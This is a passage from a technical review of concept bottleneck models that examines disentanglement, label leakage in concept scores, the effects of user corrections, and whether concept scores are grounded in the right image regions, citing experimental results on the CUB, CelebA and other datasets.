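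They also added images of a microscope lens to photographs of skin lesions. A network that had never seen this artefact in training could not have learned to rely on it. Even when almost every melanoma in the auditing data had the artefact, ICON assigned it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear classifier's figure rose to as much as 12%. For networks that learned the artefact as a shortcut, ICON's estimate at the output rose with their reliance on it, up to 43%.

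ICON assigns all the shared variance to the strongest concept, which helps in these tests because the competing concept is often irrelevant. If a network really used both beards and neckties, ICON would understate the weaker one. It is therefore better suited to ruling out irrelevant concepts than to measuring the relative influence of two concepts the network does use. Like any method based only on the labels in the auditing data, it also can't separate concepts that always occur together in that data.

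### Where accuracy, leakage and disentanglement disagree

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared five CBMs on several of these properties. The standard CBM learned from human concept labels, and the other four used VLMs instead. All five used the same concepts on each dataset. The CelebA task was to predict whether the celebrity was labelled male or female, using 39 other attributes.

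For leakage, Debole and colleagues compared linear classifiers that predict the final label from the concept scores with others that use the true concepts. They started with the concepts least related to the label, added the rest one at a time and averaged the advantage of the scores. For disentanglement, they measured how strongly each score's usefulness is concentrated on a single true concept:

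disentanglement = 1 − entropy of the usefulness shares / highest possible entropy

If a score has 80% of its usefulness for its own concept and 20% for one other, the result is 0.28 when there are two concepts in total but 0.89 when there are 112, so values from datasets with different numbers of concepts are not directly comparable. Their version of OIS is also based on usefulness instead of AUC, so its values can't be compared with those of Galliamov and colleagues.

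| Dataset and model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage (lower is better) | Disentanglement | OIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA, LLaVA answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CelebA, label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
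| CUB, standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| CUB, LLaVA answers | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| CUB, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The "LLaVA answers" model was trained on a VLM's yes-or-no answers about each photograph, and LaBo uses CLIP's similarity scores directly as concept scores. Many of the concept AUCs are below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so the actual calculation may differ from the one described. The order of the models is more informative than the exact values.

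The models rank similarly on concept AUC, disentanglement and OIS. The standard CBM ranks first on all three metrics in both datasets and on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated objects. Across all 75 training runs, the rank correlation between disentanglement and concept AUC was 0.86. The runs cover only 15 combinations of model and dataset, each repeated five times, so they are weaker evidence than 75 independent results. Still, the correlation suggests that poor disentanglement in these models comes largely from inaccurate concepts.

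The other two measures give different rankings. On CelebA, the label-free CBM predicts the label best, but its concepts are much less accurate than those of the standard CBM, which ties for last on label prediction. The model trained on LLaVA's answers comes second on concept AUC, disentanglement and OIS, yet has the most leakage. LaBo leaks about as much as the standard CBM, although its disentanglement is far lower. Debole and colleagues found no correlation between leakage and either disentanglement or OIS.

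Low leakage is not always a good sign, either. On Shapes3d, VLG-CBM had the lowest leakage of the five, at 0.06, but its label F1 was only 0.52. Debole and colleagues caution that a model with poor label predictions will show little leakage by their measure. On CUB, the label-free CBM also has almost no measured leakage, but it predicts species almost as well as the standard CBM, with much less accurate concepts. Its leakage is low because the 112 species-level labels alone identify the species so well that concept scores can rarely do better.

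### Whether to force correlated concepts apart

Some methods reduce entanglement during or after training. One objection is that concepts that are correlated in the world should also be correlated in the model. Debole and colleagues give the example of "makeup" and "lipstick". If the two are highly correlated in the data but their scores are not, at least one score is probably wrong.

If two concepts each occur in half of the photographs and agree in 90% of them, training their yes-or-no scores to be independent lowers accuracy. The scores then agree in only 50% of photographs, so in at least 40% they differ where the true concepts match, and one of the two must be wrong. Average concept accuracy therefore can't exceed 80%. ICL doesn't reflect this loss because it counts any shortfall in shared information as 0. OIS does, and it is 0.57 if one score is always correct and all the errors are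 in the other.

This objection applies to making scores independent, which is different from making vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). In the portraits, the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give scores that match in 75% of cases, as often as the concepts do. Making the two CAVs orthogonal here makes them match their named concepts more closely, because the overlap came from how the analyst calculated them.

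Concept vectors should not always be orthogonal. Suppose another network adds (1, 0) to its activations for a beard and (0.6, 0.8) for a necktie. A "beard" vector that ignores neckties must be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), and a "necktie" vector that ignores beards must be a multiple of (0, 1). These vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.6, so if they were made orthogonal, at least one score would respond to the wrong feature. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* penalises vectors that are not orthogonal, but also preserves what it calls directional correctness, so that a vector still points from examples without the concept to examples with it. It reports that removing a concept with these vectors affects correlated concepts less than using ordinary CAVs does. This is better evidence of separation than a cosine similarity of 0, because the training directly rewards orthogonality.

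The scores should therefore be as correlated as the true concepts are. A useful check is to calculate concept accuracy separately for photographs where the concepts match and where they differ. If they match in 90% of photographs, a "necktie" score that really detects beards is 90% accurate overall but wrong in every photograph where they differ. If training forces the scores to be independent and all the resulting errors fall on one score, that score can be right in every photograph where the concepts differ but in only 56% of those where they match.

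## Leakage: label information hidden in concept scores

Leakage can take the form of a hidden code, as with the "has a beak" score whose exact value revealed the species. Suppose a CBM gives photographs of summer tanagers a "red wing" score of 0.71 and photographs of cardinals a score of 0.74. Both species have red wings, so concept accuracy is perfect. Suppose also that the label predictor's total for "cardinal" is 200 × (score − 0.725) and its total for "summer tanager" is 0. The cardinal total is −3 for the tanagers and 3 for the cardinals. Softmax turns these totals into "cardinal" probabilities of about 5% and 95%, so the model separates the two species by their "red wing" scores even though both have red wings.

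This hidden code breaks when someone edits the score. If a user correctly confirms that a tanager's wing is red by setting the score to 1, the cardinal total rises to 55 and the model's prediction changes from tanager to cardinal.

Real scores show similar patterns. Moreau and colleagues trained a model to classify news articles. Its score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as expected. Early in training, the same score also separated articles about technology, music and food from one another, although none of these subjects has more to do with athletics than the others.

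According to Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that a label predictor can exploit graded concept scores in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a remedy in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, adding a connection alongside the bottleneck to carry the label information that the concepts lack. Moreau and colleagues point out that part of the prediction then bypasses the named concepts.

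### Why rounding is not always enough

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the tanager code, because 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1. But yes-or-no answers can also carry label information. Eight such answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species a different one. If the species labels influence how the concepts are trained, the model may learn to give some wrong answers because the resulting combination helps identify the species.

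Parisini and colleagues state that leakage is impossible by definition in a model that learns its concepts without the task labels and passes on only rounded scores. This prevents the most direct forms of leakage, but label information can still enter through the photograph. In an invented example, half of the photographs show cardinals, and the wing is red in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. The images are too coarse for the network to detect wing colour, but it can identify cardinals by shape with 95% accuracy. If it is trained only on the "red wing" labels, it is most accurate when it answers yes for every cardinal-shaped bird. Its rounded score then matches the species in 95% of photographs, while the real wing colour matches it in only 80%.

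### Measuring the excess

Parisini and colleagues introduced concept-task leakage (CTL) to measure this kind of excess. For a concept with score s and true value t, and a label y, it is

CTL = max(0, (I(s; y) − I(t; y)) / H(y))

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If the errors are equally common in both directions, the true wing colour shares 0.278 bits with the label and the model's answer shares 0.714 bits. CTL is therefore 0.714 − 0.278, or about 0.44. A negative difference counts as 0, because it indicates a badly learned concept, not leakage.

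A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, so one such concept among ten gives the model a CTL of only 0.044 if the others don't leak. CTL also depends on the number of classes, which makes values from different tasks hard to compare. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.6 bits, and a yes-or-no score can share at most 1 bit with the label, so its CTL can't exceed 0.13.

### Correcting concepts as a test

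If a label predictor uses each concept score as its name suggests, replacing wrong scores with true ones should improve its predictions. Parisini and colleagues base an intervention score on this idea. The score is the accuracy of a separate label predictor trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own predictor when it is given the true concepts. A score of 0 means that the model's predictor is as accurate with true concepts as one trained on them.

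They compared pairs of models with almost the same accuracy on three artificial datasets. In the table, λ is the weight of the concept error, and "unbounded" scores are raw values that haven't passed through σ:

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Scores from 0 to 1, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
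| dSprites | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Unbounded scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Scores from 0 to 1, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Scores from 0 to 1, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The last model already predicts every concept correctly, so the corrections only replace its graded scores with exact zeros and ones. Yet its accuracy falls to about 33%. The label predictor must have depended on the graded part of the scores, and neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy reveals this dependence.

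CTL and interconcept leakage (ICL) both predict the intervention score fairly well. Across six dataset versions, the correlation across models was 0.54 to 0.84 for CTL and 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL, compared with 0.27 to 0.82 for the oracle impurity score (OIS). Parisini and colleagues say that both their measures systematically outperform OIS, but ICL does so in only three of the six cases. They also call CTL's correlation significant in all six, but one has a p-value of 0.059. The models differed in λ, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so part of each correlation may reflect how well the models learned their concepts.

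The same measures point to several causes of leakage. It increases when λ is small and when scores are unbounded, because both leave more room for extra information. It also increases when the concept list is incomplete. Removing about a third of the concepts lowered the accuracy attainable from the true concepts from 100% to between 66% and 79%, and leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. Leakage was also higher in seven of nine comparisons when the label predictor was linear but the task's rule was non-linear.

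Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to corrections as certain evidence of leakage, and a good response as only weak evidence against it. The cardinal example supports the second claim. A predictor trained on true wing colours is right 95% of the time with the network's answers but only 80% of the time after correction. The intervention score is still 0, because 80% is the best accuracy possible from true wing colours. The first claim is too strong. If two equally informative concepts have swapped names, a user's corrections reach the wrong weights and accuracy falls, even though neither score carries more label information than its concept should.

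### A model with almost no measured leakage

*Measuring What Matters* tests CBMs on images of fictional robots, which the models sort into two types by their body parts. When the models used a list of concepts that annotators might compile from a limited sample, the standard CBM had a CTL of 0.052, and two models with richer concept representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The energy-based CBM, whose ICL was 0.000, had a CTL of 0.002. As with ICL, each figure comes from one training run.

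Because this model predicts the label from the image, its concept scores don't need to carry extra label information. It switches to predicting from the concepts only after a correction. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. So neither a low CTL nor a low ICL proves that an explanation is good.

By contrast, the standard CBM has a CTL clearly above 0, but its accuracy did not change when its scores were replaced with its own yes-or-no concept predictions. The scores may contain extra information, but the label predictor gains no accuracy from it. CTL measures what the scores contain, so a separate test is needed to show what the label predictor uses.

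Replacing a model's concept scores with its own present-or-absent answers is a useful test for leakage, because it does not change which concepts the model marks as present. When the label-free CBM learned from CLIP's labels, this replacement lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots that received corrections, and using the true labels instead lowered it by 14.7. *Measuring What Matters* attributes the loss to leakage. Part of the loss could also occur because corrections in this model replace moderate scores with extreme values from training (the 5th or 95th percentile).

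Correcting every uncertain prediction on real photographs gave equally different results for concepts labelled by people and by CLIP:

| Dataset | Concept labels | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | People | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species (CUB) | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species (CUB) | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

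On the bird data, the CLIP version is 45 points more accurate before someone corrects it and 26 points less accurate after. These figures come from one training run, but the difference is large.

Corrections can also help less than expected for reasons unrelated to leakage. In the robot test, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was not on the concept list. The standard CBM was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the others after every listed concept was corrected. The gain also depends on who or what makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

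### Training a model to leak less

Moreau and colleagues' model, f-CBM, adds a smooth version of CTL to the training loss to penalise concept scores that carry too much or too little label information. It also replaces the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, in which each concept's contribution to a class follows a learned curve instead of a single weight. The predictor can then handle non-linear rules, so the concept scores need to compensate less for its simplicity.

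They compared it with an independent CBM, a label-free CBM and CT-CBM, which uses a bypass during training and removes it afterwards. These are the results for news articles with the smaller CLIP network and for 15 bird species from CUB with the larger one:

| Data | Model | Task accuracy | Concept error | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
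| News | Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 1.806 | 0.388 | 0.130 |
| News | CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.296 | 0.377 | 0.136 |
| News | f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Birds | Independent CBM | 72.3% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 76.7% | 1.528 | 0.086 | 0.026 |
| Birds | CT-CBM | 77.8% | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| Birds | f-CBM | 85.3% | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

On news, f-CBM has much less leakage than the two models that are slightly more accurate. On birds, it is 13 points more accurate than the independent CBM, but its concept error is more than three times as large and its leakage is higher. Moreau and colleagues say that f-CBM has the lowest leakage by a large margin on all datasets and networks, but the bird results contradict this. The independent CBM also has the lowest concept error in all eight of their comparisons. The label-free CBM's error is very large partly because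 its training ignores the scale of the scores.

A low CTL is also weaker evidence for f-CBM than for the other models, because f-CBM trains on nearly the same quantity. Corrections are a more independent test, and on the news articles f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as corrections accumulated. The independent CBM improved at first and then declined slightly, the label-free CBM hardly changed, and CT-CBM got worse. However, f-CBM started at 97.7%, which left little room to improve, and the "true" concept values came from similarity scores calculated by other models, not from people.

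### Whether some leakage is worth having

The usual case against leakage rests on three premises:

1. A CBM's explanation presents the named concepts as the reasons for a prediction.
2. When scores leak, the label predictor also uses information that the names don't express.
3. An explanation that leaves out information the predictor used, or credits it to the wrong concept, misrepresents the prediction.

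Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the conclusion that models should have none. His argument also starts from premises about how people use CBMs:

1. Most real concept lists are incomplete, so the photograph contains label information that the concepts lack.
2. A model restricted to the concepts can't use that information, and its accuracy suffers.
3. Users will rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability.
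4. A model can use the missing information and still respond well to corrections, if the two are kept apart.

His main evidence comes from CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unnamed units to the bottleneck, identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as good (AUC 93.7% versus 93.9%). It also responded well to corrections, but only because it was trained with an extra penalty for predicting the wrong label after all concepts had been corrected. Without this penalty, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections.

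Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). He concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts in much the same way as the independent model. This is plausible for the named part of the hybrid, but a list of the top five concepts would look almost the same for both models, so it would not show why the hybrid is right about 26 more birds in every hundred.

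He also argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses the model's predictions with the true labels. The independent CBM predicts only from its 22 concept scores, so those scores completely account for its output, including its many mistakes, even though they aren't enough to identify the right species.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "leakage" for two different arrangements. In a hybrid CBM, an explanation could show that the named concepts contributed 1.7 to a total of 2.5 and the unnamed units contributed 0.8, which is true but incomplete. With the tanager code, the explanation attributes evidence unrelated to wings to "red wing", and nobody can separate it from the evidence about wings by reading the score.

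Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage tries to capture this difference with two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the representation to hold all the label information that the photograph has and the concepts lack. Localisation requires each concept's contribution to stay in the part that a correction changes. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* builds a similar separation into the model by giving each concept vectors that don't vary with the input, then adding a limited amount of input information to improve accuracy.

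### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), prove that these two conditions don't prevent harm. In an invented example, half of the birds are cardinals, and they are the only ones with red wings. The model's "red wing" answer is wrong for a random 10% of birds, and an unnamed unit is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. A label predictor that reverses the answer when the unit is 1 identifies every bird correctly. If a user corrects the wrong answers, the unit stays at 1, so the predictor reverses the corrected answers and gets those 10% wrong. Both conditions hold exactly, because the true concept determines the label and the unit adds nothing that the true concept lacks.

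Training with the penalty for errors after a full correction would discourage this arrangement, but people rarely check every concept, and the penalty doesn't cover partial corrections. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting every concept lowered the average label error, but in 91.2% of the orders this average rose above its starting value at some point. A second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error, reduced this to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

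An order counts as harmful however small the increase, and most of the increases were small. The worst average increase along an order was 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both. In models without either penalty, the increase after full correction was 0.0198. The first penalty also made the concept scores less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the second reversed only part of this.

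Correcting only some of the concepts can cause a wrong prediction even without leakage. Suppose a model classifies a bird as a cardinal if its scores for "red wing" and "cone-shaped beak" add up to more than 1.25. A bird with red wings and a curved beak scores 0.5 on both, and the model correctly rejects it. If a user corrects only the wing score, the sum rises to 1.5 and the model wrongly classifies the bird as a cardinal. Correcting the beak score as well brings the sum back to 1. The two errors had cancelled out, so correcting only one caused a mistake. All the models in the bird experiment were hybrids, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the harmful correction orders were due to leakage. Testing an independent CBM with the same concepts and orders would provide the missing comparison.

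### Telling benign from harmful leakage

Replacing each named concept's score with the model's yes-or-no prediction would expose the tanager code, since both species would then have a score of 1. If accuracy falls, the label predictor was relying on the exact scores. This reliance is not always a fault, because a graded score can also express real uncertainty about a half-hidden wing. The check is therefore most informative on photographs where the concept is plainly visible and 0.71 and 0.74 should mean the same thing.

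If leakage is benign, CTL should be close to 0 for the named scores alone, and the additional label information should be in units that the explanation reports separately. Corrections should then help at every stage, or at least do no more harm than in a model without leakage. The test needs to include small sets of corrections like those a user would make, because a model can pass when all concepts are corrected and fail when only three are.

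Even a model that passes these checks may be unsuitable for some purposes. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar could rule out a shortcut in their classifier of cats and dogs by confirming that no concept on its list described the surroundings. If the model also had 500 unnamed units, the same check would not be enough, because any of those units could respond to the background. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a legitimate concern, but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. The unnamed units may be worth having for someone who wants better predictions and the ability to correct them, but they defeat the purpose of a bottleneck for someone who reads the list to find out what the model does not use.

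## Grounding: whether a score responds to the feature it names

A concept score can match its labels in every photograph without depending on the feature in its name. A male cardinal has a red tail and a black face, so a "red tail" score could respond to the face and still be right about every male cardinal. A score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. Grounding also matters when users correct scores. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the label predictor learns to use it as evidence of the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then enters a number that describes the beak, but the predictor still uses it as evidence of the species.

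### Early tests of location

Koh and colleagues ran an early test by pasting CUB's birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, such as a forest path. In testing, they shuffled the backgrounds among species. Their CBMs misclassified 48–50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. The CBMs' concept error was about 7%, more than twice the 3% on the original photographs, which suggests that the concept scores depended partly on the background.

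*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. It also warns that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps, and that a model could predict bill length without seeing the bill. Aysel and colleagues also found that in post-hoc CBMs, the maps of important concepts often covered the whole bird or the wrong part. According to *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, the early saliency results came from data in which every photograph of a class has the same concept labels, so they may not apply to models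 trained on labels for each image.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored such maps by drawing a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak of each concept's map and counting how often the annotated body part fell inside it. Standard CBMs built on eight different networks scored only 12–26%. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, the box covers 16% of the image, so a randomly placed box would do about as well as the weaker models. Their own model, which compares image regions with learned prototypes, scored 42–71% and also identified slightly more birds. However, its maps came from the prototypes and the others from a saliency method, so the comparison isn't exact. Also, in a deep network, a value at the wing's position can depend on most of the photograph, so a peak there doesn't prove that the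 wing produced the concept's score.

Covering part of the picture is a more direct test. In one of Huang, Song and colleagues' examples, removing a bird's head lowered the probability of "gray forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tested this systematically on CUB and found that masking the body part a concept describes changed a standard CBM's score by 0.113 on average, while masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. On artificial images whose shapes occurred independently of one another, masking the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500 and masking an unrelated one changed it by 0.052. The CBM could therefore respond mainly to the right object when nothing else in the picture predicted the concept. Even then, deliberately chosen changes outside the object could move the score across almost its whole range.

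### Labels for species and labels for photographs

Saralajew and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of grounding on CUB. They first compared the species-level majority-vote labels with the original image-level labels and found that the two agree on about 82% of image-feature pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators felt most certain about raises agreement to just 84% and discards 45% of the pairs, so careless guesses explain little of the mismatch. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator marked a feature as present when the species-level label was "absent". The feature may belong to only one sex or plumage, or the annotator may have made a mistake, since only one crowdworker labelled each photograph.

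Both sets of labels have drawbacks. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) says that the original labels are too noisy and that the vote improves performance, but warns that the vote can harm fairness. The audit's results show both effects. A CBM trained on species-level labels matches those labels on 94.6% of pairs but matches the image-level labels on only 81.1%. A CBM trained on image-level labels matches those labels on 80.0% of pairs and matches the species-level labels, which were not used to train it, on 84.1%. The vote probably removes some individual errors that a model can't learn to predict.

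The 80.0% also makes the second CBM look better than it is. Its AUC is only 0.64, and guessing would give 0.5, so much of its concept accuracy must come from correctly marking concepts as absent.

The audit also offers some evidence that models trained on species-level labels recognise the species and, in effect, reproduce its list of concepts. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of one such model and compared them with the lists of all 200 species. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in only about 4 of the 112 concepts, and that list belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time. By comparison, the annotators' labels for a photograph differ from its species' list in about 20 concepts.

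### How well the true concepts identify a species

If a CBM used only the information in the concept labels, it should be about as accurate as those labels allow. To estimate that accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the image-level labels alone. The best, a small neural network, identified the species 37.5% of the time. Published CBMs often exceed 70%, and guessing gives 0.5%.

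A grounded model could exceed this figure. Suppose two species differ only in wing colour, and the annotators record that colour wrongly in 20% of photographs of each. A classifier given only the labels can be right at most 80% of the time, but a model given the photographs could be right every time. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail, such as how strongly a beak curves. Finally, the classifiers had only about 24 training photographs per species, and more might have raised their accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a range with unclear limits. An accuracy of 70% doesn't prove that the concepts are ungrounded, but it calls for an explanation of where the extra information comes from.

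### Information outside the concept scores

One possible source is a path around the scores. The audit compares a jointly trained CBM with a concept embedding model (CEM), a design that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced to improve accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes the vectors:

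v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

The label predictor receives v, while the explanation shows only p. Suppose p for "red wing" is 1 in photographs of a cardinal and a summer tanager, but v⁺ is (2, 1) for the cardinal and (1, 2) for the tanager. The explanation is the same for both birds, yet the label predictor can assign them different labels. In the audit, each vector has 16 numbers, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while a reader sees 112.

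Saralajew and colleagues measured what the displayed scores contain with leakage probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict the species from a finished model's outputs. They define three gaps:

- Bypass gap: the model's own accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on its concept scores.
- Encoding gap: the accuracy of a probe on the exact scores minus that of a probe on the rounded scores.
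- Embedding gap: the accuracy of a probe on a CEM's vectors minus that of a probe on its scores.

| Concept labels | Model | Own accuracy | Probe on exact scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Image-level | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Species-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Species-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

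The CEM's bypass gap is 15.3 points with image-level labels and 7.2 with species-level labels. Its embedding gaps are similar, at about 16 and 5 points, so the vectors contain most or all of the species information that the scores lack. The probes on the vectors are nearly as accurate as the CEM, so weak probes are unlikely to explain the gaps.

The CBM's bypass gaps are smaller, at 1.0 and 3.6 points. Saralajew and colleagues first interpret the larger gap as a sign that the model still depends on information outside the concepts, then concede that it may come from differences in training. The second explanation is more plausible, because a CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores. If it receives them before σ squeezes them, as in Koh and colleagues' models, a probe on the squeezed scores could do slightly worse.

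A small bypass gap also doesn't mean that the scores contain only the information their names describe. With image-level labels, a probe on the CBM's scores reaches 57.2%, about 20 points above the reference from the true concepts. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes 5 of those points. With species-level labels, rounding removes less than 1 point from either model, because the pattern of yes-or-no answers is enough to identify most of the birds.

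### Restricting what each score can use

To find out how species information enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues changed their model's design one step at a time. In the basic design, the network computes features at many positions in the photograph, and each concept's score is its best match at any position. The model learns only from species-level concept labels, and a probe then predicts the species from the scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 can use most of the photograph for each feature, while a BagNet uses only a small square patch. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph.

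| Network | Area each feature can use | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe on concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most of the photograph | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

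The 72.1% in the first row comes from a model trained without separate species labels, but the concept labels supplied the same information because each species has its own list of concepts. Restricting each feature to a 33-pixel patch lowers the probe's score by 29 points, bringing it close to the 37.5% reference.

Part of this fall may have other causes. Concept accuracy also drops, because a small patch can't show the shape of a bird or a pattern that extends across its wing. A BagNet may also differ from a ResNet in more than the area it uses. The last row gives clearer evidence, since only the training differs. With the species labels added, the scores predict species better (the probe's accuracy rises by 12 points) but match their names less well (concept accuracy falls by 20 points).

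Two other design choices affect the scores. The first is whether concepts share features. When all concepts had to share one feature vector at each position, concept accuracy fell to 82.5% with ResNet-50 and 77.2% with BagNet-33, and the probes did worse too. The second is how the model calculates a score. An ordinary score is the product of the embedding's length, the concept vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the embedding's length doubles every score without changing which are positive, so the length can carry information that doesn't belong to any one concept. In a separate test on a standard CBM, fixing both lengths lowered task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

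Saralajew and colleagues didn't test every combination of these choices. For example, BagNet-33 is the only model they trained with species labels, and every model in the table calculates scores without using length. They therefore present the results as evidence of how species information enters, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to the accuracy.

### Whether scores peak on the right part

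In a BagNet, the patch that produced a score is known exactly, so no saliency method is necessary. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the patch with the highest score for a concept lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated body part. They trained BagNet-33 once on each set of labels:

| Body part in the concept's name | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
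| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the photograph, so the figures for tails and legs are no better than a random position would give, apart from a possible small gain for tails with image-level labels. With species-level labels, the model usually predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the head. This works because the head is often the best clue to the species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels. Using a small patch therefore limits how much evidence a score can draw on, but the patch can still be the wrong one.

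Image-level labels weaken this tendency but don't eliminate it. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checked whether each score peaked closer to its own part than to the other. It did 56.9% of the time with image-level labels and 51.9% with species-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Both tests cover only concepts that were present and that the model correctly predicted, so they don't show where false detections come from.

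### Whether scores fall when the part disappears

CBMs and CEMs with ordinary networks don't reveal which patch produced a score, but anyone can blur a body part and see what changes. Saralajew and colleagues did this for BagNet-33 and the CEM, both trained on species-level labels. For comparison, they also blurred random areas and unrelated body parts:

| Model | Fall in score: own part blurred | Fall in score: unrelated part blurred | Fall in score: random area blurred | Species prediction changed by blurring own part |
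|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

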